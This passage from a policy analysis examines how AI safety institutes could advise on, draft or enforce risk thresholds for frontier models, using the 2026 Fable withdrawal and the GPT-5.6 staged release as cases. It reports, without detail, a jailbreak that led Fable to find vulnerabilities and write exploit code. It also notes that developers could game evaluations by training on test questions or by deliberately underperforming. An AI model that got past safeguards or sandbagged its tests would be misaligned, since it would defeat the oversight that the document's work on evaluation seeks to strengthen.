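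The comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer uses the $15 million figure and puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times that, which implies a little under $90 million. Both comparisons are consistent with a British budget of about $85 million. The $10 million figure better describes what Congress provided in 2026, while the $15 million figure better describes what CAISI could spend.

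The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so it offers no lasting increase. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. But the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had its Commerce funding bill in draft on 12 November, six weeks into the new fiscal year.

These are small sums for the work. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for outside contracts or computing. The Institute for Progress also estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million to carry out all its tasks in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. Of the $84 million, $24.6 million would pay for staff to develop evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for staff to run evaluations and monitor the field.

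The think tank is arguing for more money, so its estimate may be high, although $84 million is close to what Britain already spends. Among other things, it wants policymakers to be able to say at what capability threshold open-weight models, which anyone can download, would pose "unacceptable biosecurity risks". More money would pay for the measurements, but someone would still have to decide which risks are unacceptable.

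### The case for giving UK AISI powers

The proposals to change the institutes' position differ mainly in whether they add powers or only make the present work more secure.

| Proposal | New power over developers | Money | Would it authorise setting a tolerance level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute (May 2024) | Compel access, block releases | Over £100 million a year for a full regulatory system | In effect yes, case by case |
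| Future of AI Innovation Act (February 2026) | None | No figure for the centre | No, only testing and voluntary standards |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (June 2026) | None | $20 million a year | No, only testing and voluntary standards |

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that UK AISI's evaluations could not show whether AI products were safe. Developers can train a model on the test questions or choose the tests that suit them. They can also change a model after AISI has tested it, so a result for one version may be weak evidence about the version people use. A product's safety also depends on who uses it and for what, which testers cannot learn by examining the model alone.

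It proposed that UK AISI work with the regulators of particular industries to test products in the settings where people use them. It also proposed that Parliament give UK AISI and those regulators power to demand access to models, training data and documentation, and to block or withdraw products that appeared too unsafe. It compared this arrangement to the regulation of medicines, where drug companies help design the standards for clinical trials but a regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale.

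Like the European power of recall, this would give authority over the tolerance level, although the proposal does not require anyone to state that level in advance or give it a probability. The Ada Lovelace Institute returned to the question in 2025 with five proposed tests for the government's planned bill. According to MLex, one of them was who decides what "safe AI" means.

There is some tension in the 2024 argument, because if evaluations are too weak to show that a model is safe, they are also a shaky basis for banning one. Testing products in context would help with a medical chatbot, but less with a model that can design a pathogen, because that danger comes from a general ability that users could reach through many products. The argument's claim that evaluations are meaningless without the power to block a release also goes too far, since UK AISI has found flaws in several models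 without that power. The case for needing the power is much stronger for thresholds, which are only advisory if companies are free to ignore them.

A British power to block a model's release would have limits. A developer could release the model everywhere else, and if it published the weights, people in Britain could still download them. The Ada Lovelace Institute partly addressed this by pointing to the size of the UK market, nearly 70 million people, and recommending that Britain align its access rules with those of the EU and the United States. The EU now has such rules, but the United States does not, and the bills that would write CAISI into law would not create them.

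### The bills in Congress

The executive branch created CAISI, and FedScoop notes that Congress has not formally authorised it. A commerce secretary could therefore close it, or rewrite its duties much as Howard Lutnick did in 2025. Two bills would establish the centre in statute.

The older bill is the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced on 26 February. An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, as MeriTalk reports, but never became law. Under the bill, the centre's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The centre's 17 functions would include developing test methods and examining safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. It would work from public information and what companies chose to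 provide, and its director would gain no new enforcement authority.

The Senate bill also has a confidentiality rule that could make thresholds harder to apply. Only the centre and the company concerned could see material the company had marked confidential, though the centre could give other agencies aggregated information with identifying details removed. An official at another agency might therefore be unable to see the evidence of how close a particular model had come to a capability threshold. This makes the centre less useful even as an adviser, but companies would probably share less without some such protection.

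The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced further this year. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in June with colleagues from both parties, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would establish the centre within NIST to test models under voluntary agreements, including in classified evaluations. The director could send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council, but the bill expressly gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

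One provision would require the centre to define a "covered artificial intelligence system" within 180 days, based on the characteristics and capabilities that matter for national or economic security. The centre would coordinate with the White House science office, the intelligence director and the cybersecurity agency. The definition could look much like a capability threshold, but it would determine only which systems fell within the centre's work. A developer could still decline testing for a model that met the definition.

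Another provision would make it harder for anyone else to enforce a threshold using the centre's work. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use information that a company gave the centre to regulate that company's related activity. For example, if a developer submitted a model with its own test data, and the data showed that the model gave novices substantial help with a pathogen, a state regulator could not rely on that data to order more safeguards. It is less clear whether the ban would cover results from the centre's own tests of the model. The rule would give companies a reason to cooperate, but it would also prevent officials who might have power over a model from using the best evidence about it.

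The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the administration requested for 2027. An authorisation allows Congress to provide money later but does not itself provide any. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a ceiling that the House Appropriations Committee had imposed. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts at higher salaries than the government normally pays. The arrangement would expire five years after enactment, so it would protect CAISI from the next commerce secretary but not indefinitely.

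The bill also leaves open whether the centre should have more power. The commerce secretary may, but need not, study whether to move it from NIST to another part of the department or make it a separate agency. The study would have to make recommendations on any additional authority and on funding. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. Another department could give the centre better access to classified expertise or supercomputers, but developers would still be free to ignore it unless Congress also changed its powers.

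Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed larger changes in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft incorporates text from the Senate bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. It would also move the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors of frontier developers. Transformer judged that a section overriding state AI laws left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

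## Advising: evidence and options for a decision made by others

Advising needs no new legal powers, so UK AISI and CAISI could both do it now. An institute tests a model, estimates the risk from the results, and sets out several possible limits with the likely consequences of each. A minister or regulator, whom voters or a parliament can remove, then chooses a limit and so decides how much risk to tolerate.

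### From a test result to a set of options

The model in the earlier example had an estimated 1 in 20,000 chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. The institute could offer a minister the three limits below. The figures assume the same tenfold uncertainty as before, and a model passes only if testers are at least 95% confident that its risk is under the limit.

| Yearly limit for each model | Chance that this model is over it | Cut in risk needed to pass | Chance of an event in ten years with 20 models at the limit |
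|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | None | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 31% | Fivefold | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 87% | Fiftyfold | 0.2% |

The table presents the options without recommending one. A minister who chose the first would allow this model to be released unchanged and, if developers used their whole allowance, accept nearly a one in five chance of a disaster within a decade. The third might amount to a ban, since few safeguards cut risk fiftyfold. A good options paper would also estimate how many harmless requests the extra safeguards would block and identify which figures rest on weak evidence.

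Drawing up the options gives an institute some influence over the result. Ministers seldom choose an option they haven't been shown, so an institute that left out the strictest one would have made part of the decision itself. It could reduce this problem by letting developers, other departments and outside researchers propose options. It could also recommend an option, but it would then have to judge how bad a disaster is compared with the loss of a useful product.

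### How far UK AISI goes

UK AISI already does the testing. Before the release of Fable 5 in June 2026, it was one of several groups, along with the US government, that tried to break the model's safeguards. The groups spent thousands of hours on this in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). UK AISI also has close links to the people who would decide. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer reports that the institute's work informs regulation and that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

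Estimating what the tests mean for risk is harder, as participants acknowledged at the workshop on thresholds that UK AISI held with the OECD in February 2025. Several raised the problem of translating between capability thresholds and risk thresholds. According to the OECD, developers had set their thresholds in different ways because it was uncertain how to model risk. Participants saw value in combining several kinds of test, including studies with human subjects, which can reveal new dangers as well as measure known ones.

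Some participants warned against applying the same standard to every danger when the evidence differs as much as it does between cybercrime, an established problem, and models that act on their own, a much newer one. Their warning seems to conflict with what Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung hoped risk thresholds would do, which is hold different dangers to one standard. But an adviser could keep a single limit and report wider uncertainty for the newer danger. If a model had to meet that limit with 95% confidence, the test would in practice be stricter for the newer danger.

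Participants also agreed that thresholds involve many value judgements, which a numerical probability can hide, according to the account. A minister who saw only "1 in 10,000" might take it for a scientific finding. Some participants worried about groupthink, because developers' frameworks focus on the same few dangers, and wanted regular reviews against a broader range of scenarios.

The organisers left open how to stop developers gaming a threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one. An options paper would have to answer the second question, because a threshold has no effect until someone specifies the consequences of crossing it.

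UK AISI does not appear to have published a set of possible limits for ministers to choose from. It has little reason to, since British law gives ministers no such limit to set. It may well give franker advice in private, but people outside government could not compare that advice with what ministers do.

### The ozone limit of 2008

American regulators have used a more developed version of this procedure for air pollution since the 1970s. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on common pollutants that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". EPA staff assess the health effects and estimate how much harm would remain under alternative limits. A panel of outside experts, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, reviews that work and recommends a limit, and the head of the agency makes the final decision.

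In 2006 the committee unanimously recommended lowering the ozone limit from 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours, to between 0.060 and 0.070. In March 2008 the agency's head, Stephen Johnson, chose 0.075.

Under the Act, the agency must explain any important difference between a limit it proposes and the committee's recommendation. Johnson said that the evidence of harm became too uncertain at lower levels, and that the committee had mixed scientific judgements with policy ones. The committee replied in April that it did not endorse the new limit as sufficiently protective. So anyone could see the committee's recommendation, how the new limit differed from it, Johnson's reasons and the committee's objection.

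Some states and environmental groups sued because they thought the limit too weak, and other states and industry groups because they thought it too strict. A federal appeals court upheld the limit in *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013). The judges indicated that the agency would have needed good grounds to dismiss a scientific finding of harm at 0.070. But the committee had not made clear whether its range rested on such a finding or on its own view of how much protection was adequate, and the law left the decision about adequate protection to the agency's head.

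The committee was more careful in the next review. In 2014 it told the agency that the science supported a limit between 0.060 and 0.070, and that choosing a level within that range was a policy judgement. It then advised separately, as a matter of policy, setting the limit below 0.070. In 2015 the agency set the limit at 0.070.

An AI institute could copy this separation. It might report that a model's risk could be as high as 1 in 2,000 a year, and separately recommend that the developer cut that risk by a factor of five. A minister could then reject the recommendation without having to dispute the estimate, which would require evidence.

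Parts of this procedure would transfer poorly to AI. The committee could draw on decades of health records and on experiments in which volunteers breathed ozone, and no one has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Johnson's decision came about 17 months after the recommendation, which is longer than many AI models stay at the frontier. He had to explain his decision, but the weaker limit still stood for seven years.

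### The order of 2 June 2026

In the summer of 2026, the American government made several decisions about frontier models with far less of this structure. President Trump's order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to develop its classified cyber test and set the threshold for "covered frontier models". The Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led the work.

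The Commerce Department's consulting role does not extend to the threshold itself. The Federal Register text lists the officials whom the NSA director consults before setting it, and neither the commerce secretary nor NIST is among them. CAISI could therefore help design the test without being consulted on the threshold. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes the addition of the commerce secretary to the consultations as one of two notable changes from a May draft. The other cut the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14.

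The test covers only cyber capabilities, so it leaves out most of what worried the ministers at Seoul. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

The arrangement also lacks the outside reviewers that the ozone procedure had. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no independent experts to catch mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

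### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The government made its most drastic decision before the new process existed. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

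On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling a particular company that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. But the letter applied to foreigners from every country and identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible. It is also doubtful that answering a prompt over the internet counts as an export, because the user never receives the model itself. The public could read the letter only because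 Bloomberg published it four days later.

The government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration.

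Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the technique added very little to what attackers could already do. An official quoted by Axios gave a different reason for the withdrawal, saying the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. By that criterion, an unchanged model can become acceptable once defences improve. Both considerations are reasonable but can lead to opposite decisions, and an adviser could have shown officials which decision each supported.

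An adviser could also have compared the remedies. Anthropic trained a new automated filter to detect dangerous requests and reports that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Officials could have left Fable on sale with its existing safeguards, left it on sale while Anthropic trained the filter, or suspended it until the filter was ready. Their decision was closest to the third option, but no public document shows that anyone set out the alternatives or estimated the risk of leaving the model available for two more weeks.

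CAISI was in a position to give such advice, since it had apparently just tested the model and its head, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities. But Transformer judged that the tests carried little weight, and described the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

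Anthropic, however, reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI had reached that view of the old safeguards by 12 June, officials either overrode that view or never heard it. If CAISI reached it afterwards, its advice may have helped to end the controls, which the government lifted on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Transformer attributes the reopening to pressure from Bessent and Wiles.

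Outsiders cannot settle this, because the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that month. In the ozone case, however, readers can compare the committee's letters with the agency's explanation and see where they disagree.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While the controls were still in force, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. It showed the models to the government in advance and, at the government's request, began the release on 26 June with a preview for selected customers. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were around 20 customers and that the government had approved each one. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) says the request came from the offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The delay would reportedly give intelligence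 agencies time to look for threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models.

The strongest of the models, Sol, had not reached the "Critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI conceded in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The company gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release, but objected to government control of access becoming the long-term default.

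Officials may have set a stricter threshold than OpenAI did, or they may have accepted OpenAI's threshold and wanted more confidence that the model was below it. They did not explain which. In the first case, the next developer would need a less capable model or stronger safeguards, while in the second it might only need better tests.

The administration gave its approval by 8 July, and OpenAI made the models generally available the next day. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, since the government had forced a rival's models off the market two weeks earlier. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but it accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its argument about pressure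 is persuasive because OpenAI, though it had no legal duty to agree, had just seen what could happen to a company that released a model against officials' wishes.

### The unpublished framework

The order also called for a voluntary framework covering how developers would submit models, how the government would protect them, and which "trusted partners" would get early access. On 3 August an official announced that the framework was complete. Its contents remained secret, although Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order does not classify them. The order does classify the benchmarking process, and Axios reports that the threshold is classified too. The official explained that the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified.

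The next day, White House staff went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Companies that were not invited could not tell what the rules would require of them. By September a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favoured the large companies that had seen the rules.

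Three people familiar with the framework told Politico that it exempted open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The same day, Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to those models. An exemption would be defensible while open models are well behind the best closed ones, but much harder to defend once they catch up, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

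The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that a month later it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain directly, because UK AISI can advise ministers only about models it has seen, and most of the important ones come from American companies.

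### A trigger for review and a tolerance level

The classified threshold in the June order only triggers a review, so it is not a tolerance level. The table compares it with the other thresholds that companies and officials set that summer.

| Line | Who drew it | Consequence of crossing it | Stated publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Covered frontier model" | NSA director | Developer may offer the government up to 30 days' early access | No |
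| OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level | OpenAI | Further safeguards under the company's own framework | Yes |
| Withdrawal of Fable and Mythos | Commerce Department, with White House officials | Fable off the market until 1 July | No |
| Staging of GPT-5.6 | White House offices | Around 20 approved customers for 13 days | No |

The last two rows reflect an implicit tolerance level, because officials judged that general access was too dangerous at that moment. Transformer criticises the Fable decision for lacking a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. The classified threshold might not have filled that gap even if it had been ready in June, since it was meant to identify models worth reviewing rather than those too dangerous to sell.

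It makes sense to set the threshold for reviewing a model much lower than the threshold for banning its release, because an unnecessary review costs less than an unnecessary ban. Suppose a review costs a developer and its users $10 million, keeping a safe model off the market costs them $500 million, and releasing a dangerous one does $10 billion of harm. If a review would reliably find the danger, it is worth doing whenever the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 0.1%, while a ban is worthwhile only above about 5%. These costs are invented, but the review threshold would still be lower under most realistic figures.

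Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* similarly argues that a trigger, whether public or classified, should serve as an administrative screen. Regulators would combine it with tests for dangerous capabilities, checks on changes made after training, and attention to how widely people use a model. Officials could make mistakes if they treated the screen as a verdict, because a model below the trigger might still be dangerous in ways the screen doesn't cover, and one above it might be acceptable with good safeguards.

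An institute could advise on both the trigger and the limit on release. For the trigger, it could estimate how many harmless models each possible setting would catch and how many dangerous ones it would miss. For the limit, it would need a fuller comparison of risks, safeguards and benefits.

There is no government standard for judging jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, so Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. CAISI or UK AISI could check these scores independently. But officials would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model, and the companies have a commercial interest in setting that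 score high.

### What a duty to publish and respond would change

Confining institutes to advice has the advantage of leaving the decision to accountable officials. It also protects the testing, because developers might be less willing to show their models' weaknesses to an institute that could ban them, and its scientists might feel pressure to produce results that justified a ban the institute had already imposed. The disadvantages were evident in 2026, when officials apparently gave CAISI's tests little weight and the public could not see the results.

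A duty to publish would require the institute to release its conclusions and options, and a duty to respond would require the minister to give reasons for accepting or rejecting them. If both duties had applied in June, the Commerce Department would have had to explain whether it was comparing Fable with other models or with a world without them, and to disclose whether CAISI agreed that the danger was serious. Anthropic could have challenged particular claims, and a court would have had a record to examine.

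The ozone rule would need some changes to suit AI. It applies when the agency proposes a limit, so it reveals little about advice that never leads to a proposal. A minister might do nothing after an AI institute warns that a model is too dangerous, so the duty to respond should begin when the institute delivers its advice, whether or not the minister plans to act.

Emergencies also need a faster timetable, because officials who believe a model is helping attackers cannot wait 17 months, or even a week. A law could let them act at once and require them to give reasons within ten days. In the Fable case, those reasons would have been due on 22 June, eight days before the controls ended. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic objected to the withdrawal, but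 it too wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process.

The most serious objection to publication is that it would help attackers. Publishing the test questions would also let developers train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on them. These are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but much weaker reasons to conceal what kind of danger the test covers, how confident the testers are, or which options officials considered. Theresa Payton, White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that the government should not have to choose between national security and transparency. The institute could publish a summary and send the secret details to legislators with security clearance.

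Publication has benefits beyond accountability. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers build on the work, and noted that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws by publishing its evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

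Developers might show the institutes less if every unfavourable finding became public. An institute could wait to publish until the developer had fixed the flaw or released the model, but a warning that arrives after release is much less useful to anyone who wanted to stop the release. Ministers who knew they would have to answer the advice in public might also press the institute to soften it first.

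Even a well-designed duty would leave the minister free to choose badly, as Johnson's critics believed he did, but it would give courts, legislators and journalists something specific to question. Britain could start without a new statute. The government already replies to parliamentary select committee reports, normally within two months, and ministers could promise to answer UK AISI in the same way. They would have to answer much faster when a model is about to go on sale.

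## Drafting: writing the numbers or the standards that others adopt

An institute that drafts thresholds or standards has more influence than one that only advises, because it hands over a finished text instead of a list of options. The recipient can still change the text, but changing a number in a technical document takes expertise and a good argument. If UK AISI wrote a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 into a draft standard, a minister who preferred 1 in 100,000 would have to explain why the experts were wrong.

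How much say an institute has over acceptable risk depends on what it drafts. If it drafts a risk threshold, it states openly how much risk is acceptable. A capability threshold involves the same judgement, but readers need a risk model to work out what that judgement is. If the institute drafts a testing method, it mostly leaves the judgement to whoever uses the results.

### The proposals

*Responsible Scaling*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), comes closest to proposing numbers. It assessed Anthropic's safety framework against guidance from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and recommended that developers borrow from other industries' tolerances for "societal risk", the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. In the literature IAPS surveyed, the maximum tolerance for events that kill at least 1,000 people ranges from 1 in 10,000 to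 1 in 10 billion a year. The "broadly acceptable" level is generally 100 times lower.

Anthropic's framework sorts models into AI safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. IAPS tentatively suggested setting the level 4 threshold in the maximum range and the level 3 threshold in the broadly acceptable range. It thought Anthropic's thresholds at the time probably allowed more risk than that, and it wanted the British department, NIST or the Frontier Model Forum to eventually standardise the thresholds for everyone.

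The maximum tolerances in that literature differ by a factor of a million, from one such event every 10,000 years to one in about twice the age of the Earth. A drafter who started from these figures would still have to make most of the choice. It is also unclear how much of that choice IAPS meant to hand over. It asked for "standardized operationalizations" of risk thresholds, which could mean one number for all developers or only a common way of expressing whatever number each developer picks. The second task is much more modest and closer to what NIST already does.

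*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that the institutes draft standards together. It compares three possible coalitions on speed, legitimacy and expertise. The first consists of the 11 original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, mostly rich democracies allied with the United States. The second either adds China to that group or consists of the United States and China alone. The third is the existing AI committee of the ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies. That committee had 39 participating members at the time. The paper recommends the Seoul group for safety thresholds because its members have similar values and appetites for risk. It considers a group that includes China better suited to plans for responding to incidents, and the global committee better suited to matters such as shared terminology.

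The global committee would be a poor place to write a capability threshold, because it works by consensus and typically revises its standards every five years. The Seoul group could move faster and submit its work to the committee later. But according to the paper, most institutes, including UK AISI, would need a wider mandate and more staff.

Since 2024, there has been less reason to assume that these countries would accept the same level of risk. CAISI's duties now include opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation, and the institutes' network now focuses on measurement. Even in nuclear power, a much older industry, close allies can disagree about the acceptable level of risk. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American regulators want the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while the French limit is 1 in 100,000.

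Behrens and Özcan, writing for the think tank International Center for Future Generations (CFG), found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and that companies must then show they meet it. In AI, companies do both. CFG's *AI risk thresholds* turned this finding into recommendations for the Paris summit of February 2025. It proposed that governments agree on interim thresholds straight away, with help from the institutes, developers and the OECD, and refine them into numbers where possible. It also proposed that each country create a regulator by the end of 2025 to apply the thresholds.

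CFG calls its interim thresholds qualitative risk thresholds, but they are mostly capability thresholds, based on whether a model can help synthesise biological agents, copy itself, or alter and improve its own code. CFG would combine them with a limit on training compute. To justify starting early, it argues that an imperfect threshold protects people better than none, and that regulators in radiology and food safety also relied on expert consensus where data were limited. This is a reasonable argument for a capability threshold, which officials can tighten as they learn more. It is a weaker argument for a numerical threshold, because a figure that experts agreed on with little evidence may look more scientific than it is.

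CFG also claims that many industries define their thresholds internationally. But in CFG's own research, Behrens and Özcan write that many of the International Atomic Energy Agency's standards are non-binding and fairly general, and leave the specific thresholds to national authorities. The nuclear example therefore supports sharing principles internationally and setting the numbers nationally, and a national institute could draft those numbers without waiting for a summit.

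*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal, a treaty under which an international network of institutes would set a compute threshold, decide how to calculate it, and revise it. Above that threshold, developers would have to convince the institutes that a model did not pose an unacceptable risk. If they failed, member states would have to make sure that development paused. The institutes could also require a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a quantified level. The proposal does not specify that level or who would choose it.

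A drafter would have wide discretion over compute alone. Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier treaty proposals suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some researchers want thresholds reviewed every year, and others every couple of months.

A drafter must also decide who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement between Luca Righetti, who wants tests convincing enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, and Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide evidence that it is safe. In the earlier example, the limit was 1 in 10,000 and the estimated risk was between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 2,000. At 95% confidence, the developer could not show that the risk was below the limit, and the government could not show that it was above. The same limit would therefore allow the model's release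 under Righetti's approach and block it under Miotti and Wasil's.

| Proposal | Who drafts | Who adopts | What they draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | UK technology department, NIST or the Frontier Model Forum | Developers, in their safety frameworks | Risk thresholds, or a common way to express them |
| *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* | Institutes of the Seoul Declaration signatories | The same countries, then possibly ISO and IEC | Common safety thresholds and testing methods |
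| CFG | Governments, with institutes, developers and the OECD | National regulators | Capability thresholds and a compute limit, with numbers later |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A network of institutes | States that join the treaty | A compute threshold, possibly with quantified risk levels |

### What the American institute has drafted

In January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, the US institute came close to addressing how much risk is acceptable. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft of voluntary guidelines on preventing people from using AI models to deliberately cause harm. It recommends that developers describe who might misuse a model and how, estimate the likelihood and impact of each kind of misuse, and plan safeguards before they train the model. It also recommends that they measure how much risk a model adds beyond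 that from tools attackers already have.

When a developer must decide how much risk is too much, the draft advises it to consider "organizational risk tolerances", which may reflect its legal obligations. American federal law sets no limit on acceptable risk for frontier models, so the developer has to rely on its own. The draft also allows the tolerance to change if, for example, a model's expected benefits increase. A company that expected large profits from a new model could presumably argue that those profits count as increased benefits.

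CAISI and NIST have since drafted more guidance on testing. In January 2026 CAISI published a draft on running automated benchmark tests, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In August NIST released a four-stage method for designing evaluations. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the method helps organisations build tests around their own objectives instead of using standard ones. This flexibility helps a company with an unusual product, but two developers that design their own tests will find it harder to show that they meet the same threshold.

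The draft most relevant to thresholds is NIST SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which CAISI released on 24 November 2026. With an agreed method for evaluating uplift, a developer could replace "meaningful uplift" with a specific threshold, such as a doubling of the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks. Whether doubling is too much depends on how many people might attempt an attack and how much harm it would cause.

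Even a good method may not make results comparable enough for a common threshold. A working group on biological evaluations at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, is studying this problem. NTI (2026) warns that two findings may be comparable as measures of how well models performed a task but not support the same conclusions about uplift or biological risk. For example, if one study gave novices a week and another gave them two months, a threshold of "twice the success rate" would mean something different in each.

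Results also go out of date quickly. A 2025 laboratory study found that language models did not help novices with the steps involved in recovering a virus from genetic material. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. They also found that the accuracy of such advice had risen from the models of mid-2025 to those of 2026. A drafter who had relied on the original result might have accepted the popular explanation that novices lacked hands-on skill, which no text can supply, and concluded that text-based models could not cross a biological threshold. A standard therefore needs a rule for when developers must repeat a study.

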